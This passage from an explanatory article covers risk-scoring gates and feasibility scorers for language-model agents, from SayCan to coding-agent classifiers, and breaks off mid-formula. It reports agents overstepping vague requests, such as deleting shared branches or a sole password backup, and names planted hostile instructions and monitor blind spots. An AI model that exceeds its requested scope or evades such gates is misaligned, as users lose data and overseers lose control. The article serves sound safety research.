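# Separating action proposal from risk scoring in language-model agents

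## What is being separated, and why?

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks using a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The user states a goal in ordinary words. The model chooses a step, other software executes it and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Steps can be commands on a computer, clicks on a web page or movements of a robot arm.

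The simplest agents carry out the model's chosen action immediately. Other agents have a second component that rates each action beforehand, estimating whether it can succeed, is worth taking, or could do harm. Robotics researchers built agents of this type in 2022, and by 2026 several widely used coding agents also had such a component.

### From a request to a decision

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its coding agent, Claude Code, did more than the user wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that began with a request to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it may exist only on the programmer's machine or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

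In auto mode, software takes over most approvals from the user. A fixed rule lets the command that lists branches run, because it changes nothing. The delete command goes to a classifier, a separate language model that only decides whether a pending command may run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It first gives a quick yes or no, and if that answer is to block, it reasons at greater length before making a final decision. Anthropic judges that the delete command should be blocked, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

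The command then does not run. The agent receives a refusal and can try something milder, such as showing the user a list of candidates for deletion. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. The program can therefore allow an action, block it or ask a person. Other designs have slightly different outcomes. *DreamGuard* (2026), for instance, has a "hold" verdict that interrupts an action when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several steps.

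### The parts of the system

An action is one step that an agent submits for execution, such as a shell command or a grasp. The state is the condition of the world at that moment, including which branches exist, who owns them, and where a cup is on the table. An agent usually has access to only part of the state.

The proposer is the model that suggests one or more candidate actions. The scorer is a separate component that rates a proposed action before execution. A scorer that can stop an action is a gate, such as the classifier in the branch example. In an end-to-end agent, one model goes from observation to executed action. It may still weigh risks in its own reasoning, but no separate scorer checks the result.

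Scorers do their work in two main ways. A gate compares a score with a threshold, the score at which it stops an action or sends it to a person. *CORA* (2026), an agent for operating mobile phone apps, follows this pattern: the proposer suggests one action, a scorer turns it into a single risk number, and the action runs if the number does not exceed the threshold. A ranking scorer instead chooses among several candidates. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Router*, built an agent for network equipment that proposes five candidate commands, predicts what each would do and executes the one with the highest value of

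predicted progress − λ × predicted risk,

where λ is a number that sets how heavily risk counts against progress.

Action proposal and risk scoring can be separate calls to the same model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one, Qwen Code, the same model filled both roles, and only the instructions and inputs differed between the two calls.

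### Feasibility, value and risk

A feasibility score estimates the probability that an action would succeed if the agent tried it now. A value score estimates how much the action advances the whole task. A risk score estimates the probability or expected severity of harm. The network agent of Chen and colleagues shows how widely these scores can differ for the same action. Routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes with neighboring routers, called peers.

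- Suppose one peer needs a reset. The command "clear bgp *" is perfectly feasible, since the router accepts it and resets the peer. It also resets every other peer, which can cut off traffic for a time. This action is feasible and harmful.
- Suppose the operator wants the detailed status of one neighbor. The command "show ip bgp summary" runs without trouble and changes nothing, but it prints only an overview. It is safe and useless.
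- For the same request, "show bgp neighbor 10.0.0.1" looks like the right question. The router does not support that form of the command, so the action is harmless, relevant and infeasible.

An action can even complete the task and do damage at the same time. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with a casual request to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were trash. Three also deleted a backup that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A test that checked only whether the trash was gone would have passed them. For this reason, *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a test set for agents that operate a desktop computer, labels proposed actions as allowed, unrelated (off the task but harmless) or unsafe.

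Many of these scores are based on value functions, which come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A value function gives the total reward a program can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then continues as usual. In a maze with a prize at the exit, a turn toward the exit has a high value even though the turn itself earns nothing.

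Feasibility and risk fit the same scheme with a different choice of what to count. If a robot earns 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing, its expected reward is the probability of success, and SayCan, the kitchen-robot system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described, uses value functions in this way. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, count violations of a safety constraint:

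Q_risk(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ) ].

Here s is the current state, a is the proposed action, and E is the expected value. C is 1 in a state that breaks the constraint and 0 in every other state. γ is a factor of at most 1, and values below 1 make later events count for less. If γ equals 1 and the run stops at the first violation, the sum is the probability that the robot will ever break the constraint.

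Ranking actions only by their probability of harm can put them in the wrong order. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is among the worst cases. A gate that used only probability would rank a likely overwrite of the scratch file above an unlikely deletion from the database.

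### How a scorer can be wrong

A risk scorer is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it assigns a 10% risk to each of 200 actions, about 20 of them should cause harm. A scorer can rank actions correctly and still be poorly calibrated, for instance by giving 30% to actions that cause harm 3% of the time. Correct ranking is enough for choosing the least risky candidate, but a rule such as "stop anything above 10%" works as intended only if the scores are calibrated. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety layer for agents that use software tools, therefore corrects its raw risk scores against labeled examples.

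Two error rates matter for a gate. The miss rate is the share of dangerous or unauthorized actions that the gate lets through. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. The following table uses invented counts for 1,000 proposed actions.

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous or unauthorized | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 19 | 931 | 950 |
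| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false-block rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. The gate is right about 971 of the 1,000 actions, but a gate that allowed everything would be right about 950. Although the false-block rate is low, nearly a third of the 59 blocked actions were acceptable, because acceptable actions are so much more common.

A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. It might cut the misses from 10 to 5 and raise the false blocks from 19 to 95, and about two of every three refusals would then block legitimate work.

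All these figures depend on which actions someone judged acceptable. For each task, Yang and colleagues list the objects that the agent may change. An action is out of scope if it names any object not on the list, regardless of the gate's decision. Another evaluator could write a different list and get a different miss rate for the same gate.

### The case for a separate scorer

Developers train a proposer to finish tasks, and a safety check is one more step before a task is finished. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives this as a reason for the gate in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to the paper, the main agent is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, whereas the reviewing agent only has to decide whether an action should run. The paper reports no experiment that isolates this effect.

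Older work in robotics offers some support for this argument. Thananjeyan and colleagues gave a robot one policy for the task and another that takes over when the risk score crosses a threshold. Compared with five methods that use a single policy both to complete the task and to avoid violations, this arrangement traded violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot. The robots learned by trial and error and used no language model, so the result makes the argument plausible for language-model agents but doesn't establish it.

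A gate can also stop a dangerous action without a diagnosis of its cause. Anthropic lists four possible causes: excess initiative, an honest mistake about what a command will affect, hostile instructions planted in a file or web page, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. Blocking the action is the remedy for each. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that a persuasive but false justification cannot sway the verdict. An end-to-end agent has no comparable way to judge an action separately from its own argument for it.

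Separation makes testing easier as well. Researchers can record a set of proposed actions, run different scorers on them and compare the verdicts without executing anything. They can also tell whether a failure came from the proposals or the selection, which they cannot do when a single model produces a single action. Chen and colleagues split the probability of success into two factors, the probability that the candidates include a workable action and the probability that the scorer picks a workable one when the candidates include one. If 90 of 100 candidate sets contain a workable command and the agent executes one in only 60 cases, better proposals can fix at most 10 of the 40 failures, and the other 30 are selection errors.

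Finally, one component can handle language while another holds knowledge of the machine or site. A language model can suggest using a vacuum cleaner on a spilled drink in a kitchen that doesn't have one. A much smaller model may be able to learn what a particular robot can do, or how a particular router responds, from records of that equipment in use. In the network agent, the proposers had up to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The scorer started with a model of 0.6 billion parameters and 300 labeled records of executed commands.

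### The case against

Every check takes time and computation. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, each check sends a portion of the session's record to the classifier and adds a round trip before the action can run. Developers reduce this overhead by checking only some actions. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran without review inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. However, harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn against treating the system as a guarantee of security.

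Handing a decision to a second component can also lose context. A user may tell Claude Code early in a session not to publish any changes. The classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, but the instruction may be gone if the program has shortened the conversation to save space. The documentation recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must hold. Some context is also withheld deliberately. Claude Code's classifier does not receive the results of earlier commands, because they could contain hostile instructions. So when the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got that name from a real list of jobs or made it up.

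The most basic objection is that a scorer can judge only from its inputs. Yang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying that only the user's own files may be deleted. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the permission checker approves. Once the request includes the ownership rule, the checker blocks the same command. A better scorer might not have helped in the first case, because nothing in the request ruled out the deletion. The remedy may belong in the request rather than the scorer. When the researchers added such rules to the requests and reran the tasks from the start, the agents no longer proposed any out-of-scope actions, so the checkers had none to catch.

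### What a fair comparison requires

The two sides disagree about whether an agent with a scorer does less harm than an equally useful version without one, which can be measured. Usefulness must be held equal because a gate that blocks every action prevents all harm but also all work. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents act under risk, builds this condition into its scoring. It pairs situations in which some action fulfills the request and avoids the danger with similar situations in which no action does both. When such an action exists, the agent should find it, and refusing merely because there is a risk counts as an error. Otherwise, the agent should refuse, warn or ask.

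To show whether a risk scorer helps, an evaluation has to compare whole tasks with the scorer on and off. Error rates on single actions are not enough, because an agent may respond to a refusal by finding a safe route, giving up or reaching the same harmful result through another command. The comparison also needs a stated baseline, since a scorer that improves on no checks at all may still do worse than a careful person who reads every command.

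Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran a test of this form on 45 desktop tasks, each with a safe way to finish and a tempting unsafe shortcut. Without a gate, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. With the strongest gate they tested, unsafe completions fell to 33.3% and safe completions stayed at 62.2%. Advocates of separation predict this pattern, but the drop in unsafe completions was two tasks.

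## How did SayCan combine a language model's suggestion with a robot's estimate of success?

SayCan, the kitchen robot system this design descends from, separated proposing actions from estimating their success mainly to make the robot useful, and secondarily to make it safe. Language models could interpret loosely worded requests, but they kept suggesting things a robot couldn't do. Ichter and Hausman (2022) report in *Towards Helpful Robots* that when asked for help with a spilled drink, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested a vacuum cleaner, and FLAN, a Google model, apologized for the spill. Neither model had any information about the kitchen or the robot in it.

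Ahn and colleagues built SayCan at Google with Everyday Robots, a robot maker under the same parent company. They gave a language model a fixed menu of skills, which are short behaviors such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the coke can". At each step, the language model rates every skill for usefulness (the "Say" part), and a second component rates every skill for feasibility (the "Can" part). The robot then executes the skill for which the product of the two ratings is highest. The language model is the proposer, although it spreads probability over the menu instead of naming one action. The second component is a scorer that helps rank the skills but doesn't block any of them.

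### The rule and its assumptions

Suppose a user gives the instruction i, the world is in state s, and the robot is considering a skill with the description ℓ. The robot needs the probability that trying this skill now will advance the instruction. The attempt either succeeds or fails, so

p(progress) = p(success) × p(progress if it succeeds) + p(failure) × p(progress if it fails).

Ahn and colleagues make two assumptions. A failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second term. A skill that succeeds makes progress with probability p(ℓ | i), the probability that it is the right next step for the instruction. That leaves

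p(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ p(success | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor comes from the robot's side and the second from the language model. The language model's factor is the likelihood of one phrase among everything the model could write next, so the product serves to compare skills and is not itself a probability of progress.

Under the first assumption, every failure counts as zero progress, whether the robot misses a glass when grasping for it or knocks it off the counter.

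The second assumption is that a skill's usefulness does not depend on the state. *Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by a team that included several SayCan researchers, derives a similar product by assuming that the instruction and the state are independent, both in general and given any candidate text. Real requests often violate this assumption. One of SayCan's test instructions was "I left something on the table, can you throw it away?" The right object depends on what is on the table, but the language model receives no image of the table.

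The likelihood of a phrase is also an imperfect estimate of the probability that it names the right step. A model multiplies the likelihoods of the phrase's parts, so a longer description tends to score lower, however good the step is. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) calls phrase likelihood "a rather poor scoring function" for this reason. Its planner labels the options with letters and uses the probability of each letter, which removes the effect of length.

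### One step of the algorithm

SayCan repeats the following loop:

1. The program gives the language model the user's request and the opening of a numbered plan ("I would: 1."), after 17 examples of requests with finished plans.
2. For each skill on the menu, the language model computes how likely the skill's description is as the next entry in the plan.
3. For each skill, the scorer estimates the probability of success in the current state.
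4. The program multiplies the two numbers and the robot executes the skill with the highest product.
5. The program adds that skill to the plan and starts again with the new state, until the winning entry is "done".

SayCan's planning depends heavily on the example plans. In a text-only simulator with 50 instructions, the system planned 10% of them correctly without any examples and 88% with all 17, counting only plans that ended with "done".

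Suppose a user has spilled a drink and asks for something to clean it up. The robot is next to the user, with an empty gripper and no sponge in view. The numbers below are invented. The remaining 5% of the language model's probability goes to other skills.

| Skill | Right next step (language model) | Success now (scorer) | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
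| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| pick up the coke can | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| put down the sponge | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.030 |
| done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The language model ranks "pick up the sponge" first, which would be sensible if the robot had a sponge in front of it. It doesn't, so the robot would almost certainly fail, and the low success estimate moves the skill down to fourth place. The robot executes "find a sponge" instead and drives to the sponge. Once the camera shows the sponge, the success estimate for picking it up rises, and that skill can be selected in the next round.

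The table also gives "put down the sponge" a success estimate of 1, even though the robot is holding nothing. SayCan assigns that value to every put-down command and relies on the language model to place such commands after a pickup.

### Where the success estimates came from

For picking things up, Ahn and colleagues learned the estimate with temporal-difference reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Three people saw the command and a video of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if at least two of them judged that the robot had carried out the command.

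The method keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each motion a in each state s and moves it toward a target:

target = R + γ Q(s′, a′).

R is the reward for the motion, s′ and a′ are the state and motion that follow, and γ is the discount factor. If the gripper closes on a can and the attempt succeeds, the estimate for the closing motion moves toward 1. On later passes, the estimate for the approach moves toward the estimate for closing, and so on back to the start of the attempt. If γ is 1, the correct value at every point is the probability that the attempt will succeed from there. The feasibility of the whole skill is the highest Q among the motions available in the current state.

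This training took place largely in a simulator, with images altered to look more like camera footage. Ahn and colleagues trained the controller that moved the real arm separately, to imitate 68,000 demonstrations, which people had recorded by steering ten robots over 11 months, and 12,000 successful runs by earlier controllers. They used this controller because it succeeded more often. The scorer therefore estimated the success of a different controller from the one the robot ran. Its output is a better guide to whether an object is present and within reach than to how often the real arm would succeed.

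The raw values were also on the wrong scale. They bottomed out at about 0.2 when a pickup was impossible and peaked at about 0.5 when it succeeded. The researchers chose those two end points by trial and stretched the range between them:

feasibility = (v − 0.2) / 0.3, cut off at 0 and 1.

A raw value of 0.35 becomes 0.5, and 0.47 becomes 0.9. Suppose the robot has just found the sponge, and the language model gives 0.60 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.35 to "bring it to you", which is a driving skill with a success estimate of 0.95. If picking up keeps its raw value of 0.47, its combined score is 0.28 and driving's is 0.33, so the robot returns to the user with nothing in its gripper. With the stretched value of 0.9, the score for picking up rises to 0.54, so the robot picks up the sponge first.

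This step, which Ahn and colleagues call calibration, only puts pickup scores on the same scale as the scores for other skills. It does not ensure that pickups scored at 0.9 succeed nine times out of ten, and the paper does not report checking whether they do.

The other skills in the main test had no learned estimate. For driving, the score falls with distance and reaches zero at 100 meters. A destination five meters away would get 0.95, so the score hardly varies within a kitchen. The printed formula leaves out the current distance, apparently by mistake. "Done" has a fixed score of 0.1, and a separate rule keeps the robot from repeating a skill it has already completed.

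### The test on 101 instructions

Ahn and colleagues tested the system with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, on a wheeled robot with one arm. They gave it 101 instructions involving 15 objects and five locations, ranging from "let go of the coke can" to requests that take ten or more steps. The robot worked in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. Raters judged planning (whether the chosen skills could fulfill the request) separately from execution (whether the robot did fulfill it).

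In the mock kitchen, planning succeeded on 84% of the instructions and execution on 74%. In the real kitchen, planning succeeded on 81% and execution on 60%, so the change of room affected the robot's choice of skills less than its movements. On instructions that spelled out each step, such as "pick up the apple and move it to the trash", planning stayed at 93% while execution fell from 87% to 47%.

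To measure what the feasibility scores contributed, the researchers tested two versions of the system without them. One version executed whichever skill the language model rated highest. The other let the language model write its plan freely, then replaced each step with the skill on the menu closest in meaning. The table gives planning success for each type of instruction.

| Instructions | Number | SayCan | Language score only | Free generation, matched to skills |
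|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single skill | 15 | 100% | 73% | 87% |
| Abstract nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 53% | 53% |
| Abstract verbs ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Every step spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Dependent on the current state | 11 | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| Crowd-sourced wording | 15 | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |

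SayCan's largest gain was on state-dependent instructions, as the theory predicts. These repeat one request from different starting points, for instance with the can still on the table or already in the gripper. SayCan planned seven of these 11 correctly, compared with two for the language score alone. The feasibility score added little when the user had already spelled out a workable sequence, and free generation did better there by one instruction out of 15. Because the groups are so small, the overall pattern is more reliable than any single row.

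The gain of 17 percentage points somewhat overstates the value of the scorer. Free generation also lacks feasibility scores but reached 74%, so part of the 67% version's deficit comes from how it ranks phrases. The gain over free generation is 10 points. The researchers compared only planning, so the effect of the scores on completed tasks is unknown. Neither planning success nor task completion accounts for damage.

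Feasibility scores helped the weaker language model more. Ichter and Hausman report that they raised planning success from 38% to 70% with FLAN and from 67% to 84% with PaLM. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference makes sense, since a better proposer leaves fewer mistakes for a scorer to correct. Removing the language model hurt performance far more than removing the scorer. When Ahn and colleagues fed the instructions directly to the robot's controller, it completed none of them. When they matched each instruction to the most similar known command, it completed 9%, all of them requests for a single skill.

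The language model caused 65% of SayCan's planning errors, and the feasibility scores caused the other 35%. The language model often ended long tasks too early, bringing only one of two objects, and it made mistakes with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Prompting it to write a short explanation before rating the skills helped with negation. The feasibility errors were mostly misjudged states.

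A poor feasibility score can contribute little, as the drawer skills later added to SayCan show. Ahn and colleagues scored the skills for opening, filling and closing drawers with a simple rule that treated every drawer action as possible if the robot was next to the drawer. Over 21 runs, planning succeeded every time but execution succeeded only 33% of the time, mainly because the robot failed to open the drawer wide enough or close it completely. The researchers acknowledge that the system does not easily recover when a skill fails despite a high score.

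### No minimum score

SayCan sets no minimum threshold for the product, so it executes the skill with the highest product, however low that is. If every number in the right-hand column of the sponge example were a hundred times smaller, the robot would do the same thing.

The nearest equivalent is "done", which Ahn and colleagues gave a small fixed feasibility score so that the robot would stop when nothing else was feasible. To beat a fully feasible skill, "done" needs a language score more than ten times as high, which also counteracts the language model's tendency to finish early. In one run with two sodas to deliver, the feasibility scores kept the robot going after the first can. But in the sponge example, the product of the two scores for "done" is only 0.002, so any skill with a product of 0.003 would beat it. When "done" is selected, the robot cannot tell whether the task is complete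 or impossible.

SayCan also has no option to ask for help. Ren and colleagues describe a robot that is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the kitchen has a plastic bowl and a metal one. SayCan would pick whichever bowl scored higher, however small the difference, whereas their robot asks a person when more than one option remains plausible.

The rule also looks only one step ahead. In *Text2Motion*, Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023) tested a modified SayCan on tabletop tasks in which early steps constrain later ones. For example, a robot may need to pull a distant box closer with a hook, and a grip that works for lifting the hook can be wrong for pulling with it. On two such tasks, SayCan completed 50% to 80% of the intermediate goals but never more than 20% of the tasks, because it chose skills that were feasible at the time but didn't form a feasible sequence. Text2Motion simulates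 the whole sequence before the robot moves. SayCanPay, another successor, adds a score for how much each action contributes to the final goal.

### "Can" without "should"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a different objection in 2022. He credited the Google team with including a feasibility check, but imagined a user telling the robot to put the cat in the dishwasher. The robot may well be able to do it, but Marcus asked, "should it be done?" He noted that the same thing could happen by accident if a user says "put it in the dishwasher" and the language model takes "it" to mean the cat.

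SayCan's formula can give a harmful action a high score. If a user explicitly tells the robot to hurt a cat, the matching skill gets a high language score, and if the cat is within reach, it also gets a high feasibility score. If these scores are 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.72, and the formula has no third factor to lower it. More accurate feasibility estimates would not help, because the action really is feasible. The language model might give a cruel or dangerous step a low score on its own, but SayCan uses that score to estimate whether a step is the right next one toward the user's goal, which a harmful step can be.

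Google relied on safeguards outside the formula. Vanhoucke (2022), in *Making robots more helpful with language*, wrote that the system could issue only commands that were safe for a robot to perform, and that the robots also had force limits and emergency stops. Ichter and Hausman likewise present the fixed menu of commands as a safety benefit. This is a fair reply for the robot as tested, since none of its commands involved cats or dishwashers. It becomes less convincing as the menu grows, because the safety of a command often depends on the circumstances. For example, a robot can safely put down a full water bottle on a counter but not on a laptop.

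A safety score can be included as another factor in the product, and Huang and colleagues did this the year after SayCan. In a simulated task of packing boxes, they multiplied the language and feasibility scores by a third number that is close to zero for any command mentioning a knife or a red box, which represented hazards. Success on these tasks, which included obeying the safety rules and some user preferences, rose from 11% with the language model alone to 79%. The researchers introduced the feasibility, safety and preference scores at the same time, so the share of the improvement due to the safety score is unknown. The safety score is also a hand-written word filter, so it would block a knife in any context and miss hazards it doesn't name.

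### From skill menus to vision-language-action models

Scoring every option at every step takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows with each new skill or object. Huang and colleagues applied the feasibility scores word by word as the language model wrote. On their tabletop tasks, SayCan succeeded 64% of the time and the simplest version of their method 50%, but SayCan processed about 114 times as much text. A version with a more thorough search reached 60% while processing about four times as much text as the simplest version.

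They also tested a version in the physical kitchen that let an object detector influence the language model's reasoning before SayCan's usual scoring. When the instruction named the object, both systems planned 85% of tasks correctly. When it did not, as in "bring me the fruit", SayCan planned 33% correctly and the new version 58%. This fits the weakness in SayCan's second assumption, because the language model needed information about which fruit was there. Huang and colleagues conceded that combining separate models in this way might be more limiting than using a single model that handles both language and the physical scene.

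Much of robotics then moved toward single vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot motion. These models don't need a menu of named skills or a separate success estimate for each skill. Google DeepMind (2025) released one called Gemini Robotics 1.5, which reasons in steps before the robot moves, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor in November 2026. The meaning of "affordance" has also shifted, from a probability of success in SayCan to a region of the image in *Afford-VLA* (2026), which the model computes internally to mark where the robot should act.

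Some recent work still uses a separate score. According to *V-VLAPS* (2026), vision-language-action models usually react only to the latest image, without planning far ahead, and may not recover from a failure in an unfamiliar scene. To address this, *V-VLAPS* leaves the model unchanged, uses it to propose actions, and trains a value function to guide a search among them.

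## How are feasibility, value and risk scores learned?

A scorer learns from example actions, each labeled with how well it worked or how dangerous it was. Training reduces a loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels. SayCan's labels came from a robot's own successes and failures at picking things up. Later systems take their labels from a planning program's solutions, the final results of whole tasks, logs of failed actions, or judgments about danger. Others skip this training and use a general language model with a written policy.

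### Demonstrations and planner data

Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, added a value score to SayCan's two factors. A language model proposes several candidate actions, usually six, with a probability for each ("Say"). One small model estimates whether each action is feasible ("Can"), and another estimates how much it advances the goal ("Pay"). The program ranks the candidates by

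Say × Can × Pay.

SayCanPay trains its Can and Pay models on 400 to 800 solved tasks per task type. A conventional planning program supplied most of the solutions. Both models receive the goal, the starting situation, the steps so far and one candidate action.

For Can, the planner's next action is the positive example, and actions from other points in the same solution or from other tasks are the negatives. If a purple box is behind a locked yellow door and the agent has just picked up the key, "toggle yellow door" is labeled 1 and "pick up purple box" is labeled 0. Can scores every action in the set, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the positive action's share of the total score. These labels only approximate feasibility, because the planner takes one action even when several are possible, and training can treat the others as impossible.

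For Pay, the last action of a solution gets the label 1, the one before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.6, the last three labels are 0.36, 0.6 and 1. Unrelated actions get 0. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the label.

SayCan commits to one action at a time. SayCanPay completes a whole plan before the agent acts, and can keep three partial plans as it does so. It extends each with every candidate action and retains the three extended plans with the best average score per step. In BabyAI, a grid world with keys and locked doors, keeping a single plan let the language model Vicuna solve 62 of 100 tasks alone, 81 with Can, and 88 with Can and Pay. Keeping three plans raised these totals to 72, 94 and 94. Adding Pay to Can therefore did not increase the number solved with three plans, but it did shorten some plans. On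 a separate set of 100 tasks, it raised the number of successful plans as short as the planner's from 56 to 62.

Failures typically occur when the situation differs from the scorers' training data. Hazra and colleagues tested this on a task of sorting colored blocks into bowls, using new colors and more blocks. Another language model, Flan-T5, solved 96 of 100 of these tasks without the scorers, 22 with Can and 24 with both scorers. The model was already proposing the right actions, but the scorers ranked other actions above them. The scorers still helped in new BabyAI layouts, where using both raised Flan-T5's successes from 1 to 28.

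### Outcomes of whole tasks

Many tasks have no planner to copy. An agent in an online shop may find out only at the end whether it bought the right product, and a failure doesn't show which of its ten steps was the mistake. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree search to spread the final reward over the steps. The agent samples five actions from a given point, plays the new branches through to the end, and passes each final reward back to the steps that led there. It does this up to 30 times, concentrating on promising branches. An action's value is the average final reward of the runs that included it.

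The researchers then took the most successful run and paired each of its actions with the lowest-valued alternative at that point. They trained a separate language model on these pairs with the loss

−log σ( β log[π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)] − β log[π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)] ).

Here a⁺ is the better action and a⁻ is the worse one. π is the probability the model being trained gives an action, and π₀ is the probability a frozen copy gives it. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better action becomes more probable relative to the frozen copy and the worse one becomes less probable. The resulting score can rank candidates but isn't a probability of success.

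On WebShop, a simulated store, this scorer raised a small agent's average reward from 0.30 to 0.61 by choosing among five candidate actions at each step. The gain was smaller for GPT-4-turbo, from 0.58 to 0.64. Zhai and colleagues attribute the smaller gains for other agents to actions the scorer had not seen, since a different model had produced its training data. On held-out pairs of actions, the scorer picked the better one 83% of the time on WebShop and 67% of the time on a question-answering task where the reward was either 0 or 1.

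A tree search has to return to the same point and try something else. That is easy in a simulated store, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li et al., 2026) points out that an agent cannot undo sending an email or deleting a file. Researchers have found several ways to avoid the repeated attempts.

One is to learn from ordinary runs. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, estimated the value of each step from the scores of neighboring steps and the final reward, a version of the temporal-difference method behind SayCan's value functions. Their loss has two parts:

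½(Q − Q̂)² + β(ΔQ − ΔQ̂)².

Q is the scorer's output, Q̂ is the label, and Δ is the change since the previous step. The second part trains the scorer to track progress between steps as well as the overall chance of success. Labels from repeated attempts required 1.5 to 2.8 times as much generated text and gave worse results.

Xi and colleagues also found that widening a search can lower an agent's success rate, which matters for any scorer used in a search. With a scorer trained only to judge final outcomes, a small WebShop agent completed 19.5% of tasks when it kept two plans and tried two actions for each, but 8.0% when it kept eight and tried eight. A wider search finds more bad actions that the scorer overrates, and then selects them. With the new scorer, the same widening raised success from 30.5% to 62.5%.

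Another approach starts from logs of past work, which record what happened after the chosen action but not what would have happened after the alternatives. To estimate those missing outcomes, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, matched similar situations in which agents had chosen different tools, simulated sequences of tool calls, and asked a language model to predict how each option would turn out. The simulation can make a rare but correct choice look unreliable. It draws every tool's success rate around the same overall average, so two options differ mainly in how often past agents followed each path.

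The pilot study shows why it is useful to score actions before executing them. Of the failed runs, 95% could not be recovered by going back one step, and 76% could not be recovered by going back four. When agents had a choice of tools, the model's top choice had a lower success rate than an alternative 49% of the time.

Oh and colleagues avoid labels altogether. Developers often finish a language model with reinforcement learning. If this training has reached its optimum, then

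advantage of an action = β log[π_after(action) / π_before(action)],

where the advantage is how much better the action is than the average one in the same state. Anyone with both versions of the model can compute the score. The researchers used it to choose the best of eight complete attempts on four sets of tasks. A Qwen model's success rate rose to 62.1%, compared with 54.7% for an average attempt and at most 54.9% with scorers trained on labels. The method cannot work on a commercial model whose earlier version is secret, and the score reflects whatever the developer rewarded. If that reward ignored damage, so does the score.

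Scorers trained on one set of tools may not suit another. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao et al., 2026) tested scorers on pairs of tool calls, one correct and one plausible but wrong. Two scorers trained to imitate labeled answers did well on data like their training set, but their accuracy fell by 20.4% and 13.6% in relative terms on unfamiliar data. A third, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct choice, still improved. Many scorers built for mathematics or web browsing were at most 55% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

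### Contrasts between valid and invalid actions

A feasibility scorer can also learn from recorded failures. Banerjee (2026), in *CWM*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on logs from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The input is a description of the current state and one action, and the score f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the action's wording. Each valid action a⁺ appears with 16 negatives:

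- actions that changed nothing, such as pushing an immovable object
- actions that the simulator refused, such as eating something inedible
- actions from another task that don't fit the current one, such as heating water when the task is to cool it.

The main part of the loss is

−log[ exp(f(a⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(f(a)/τ) ],

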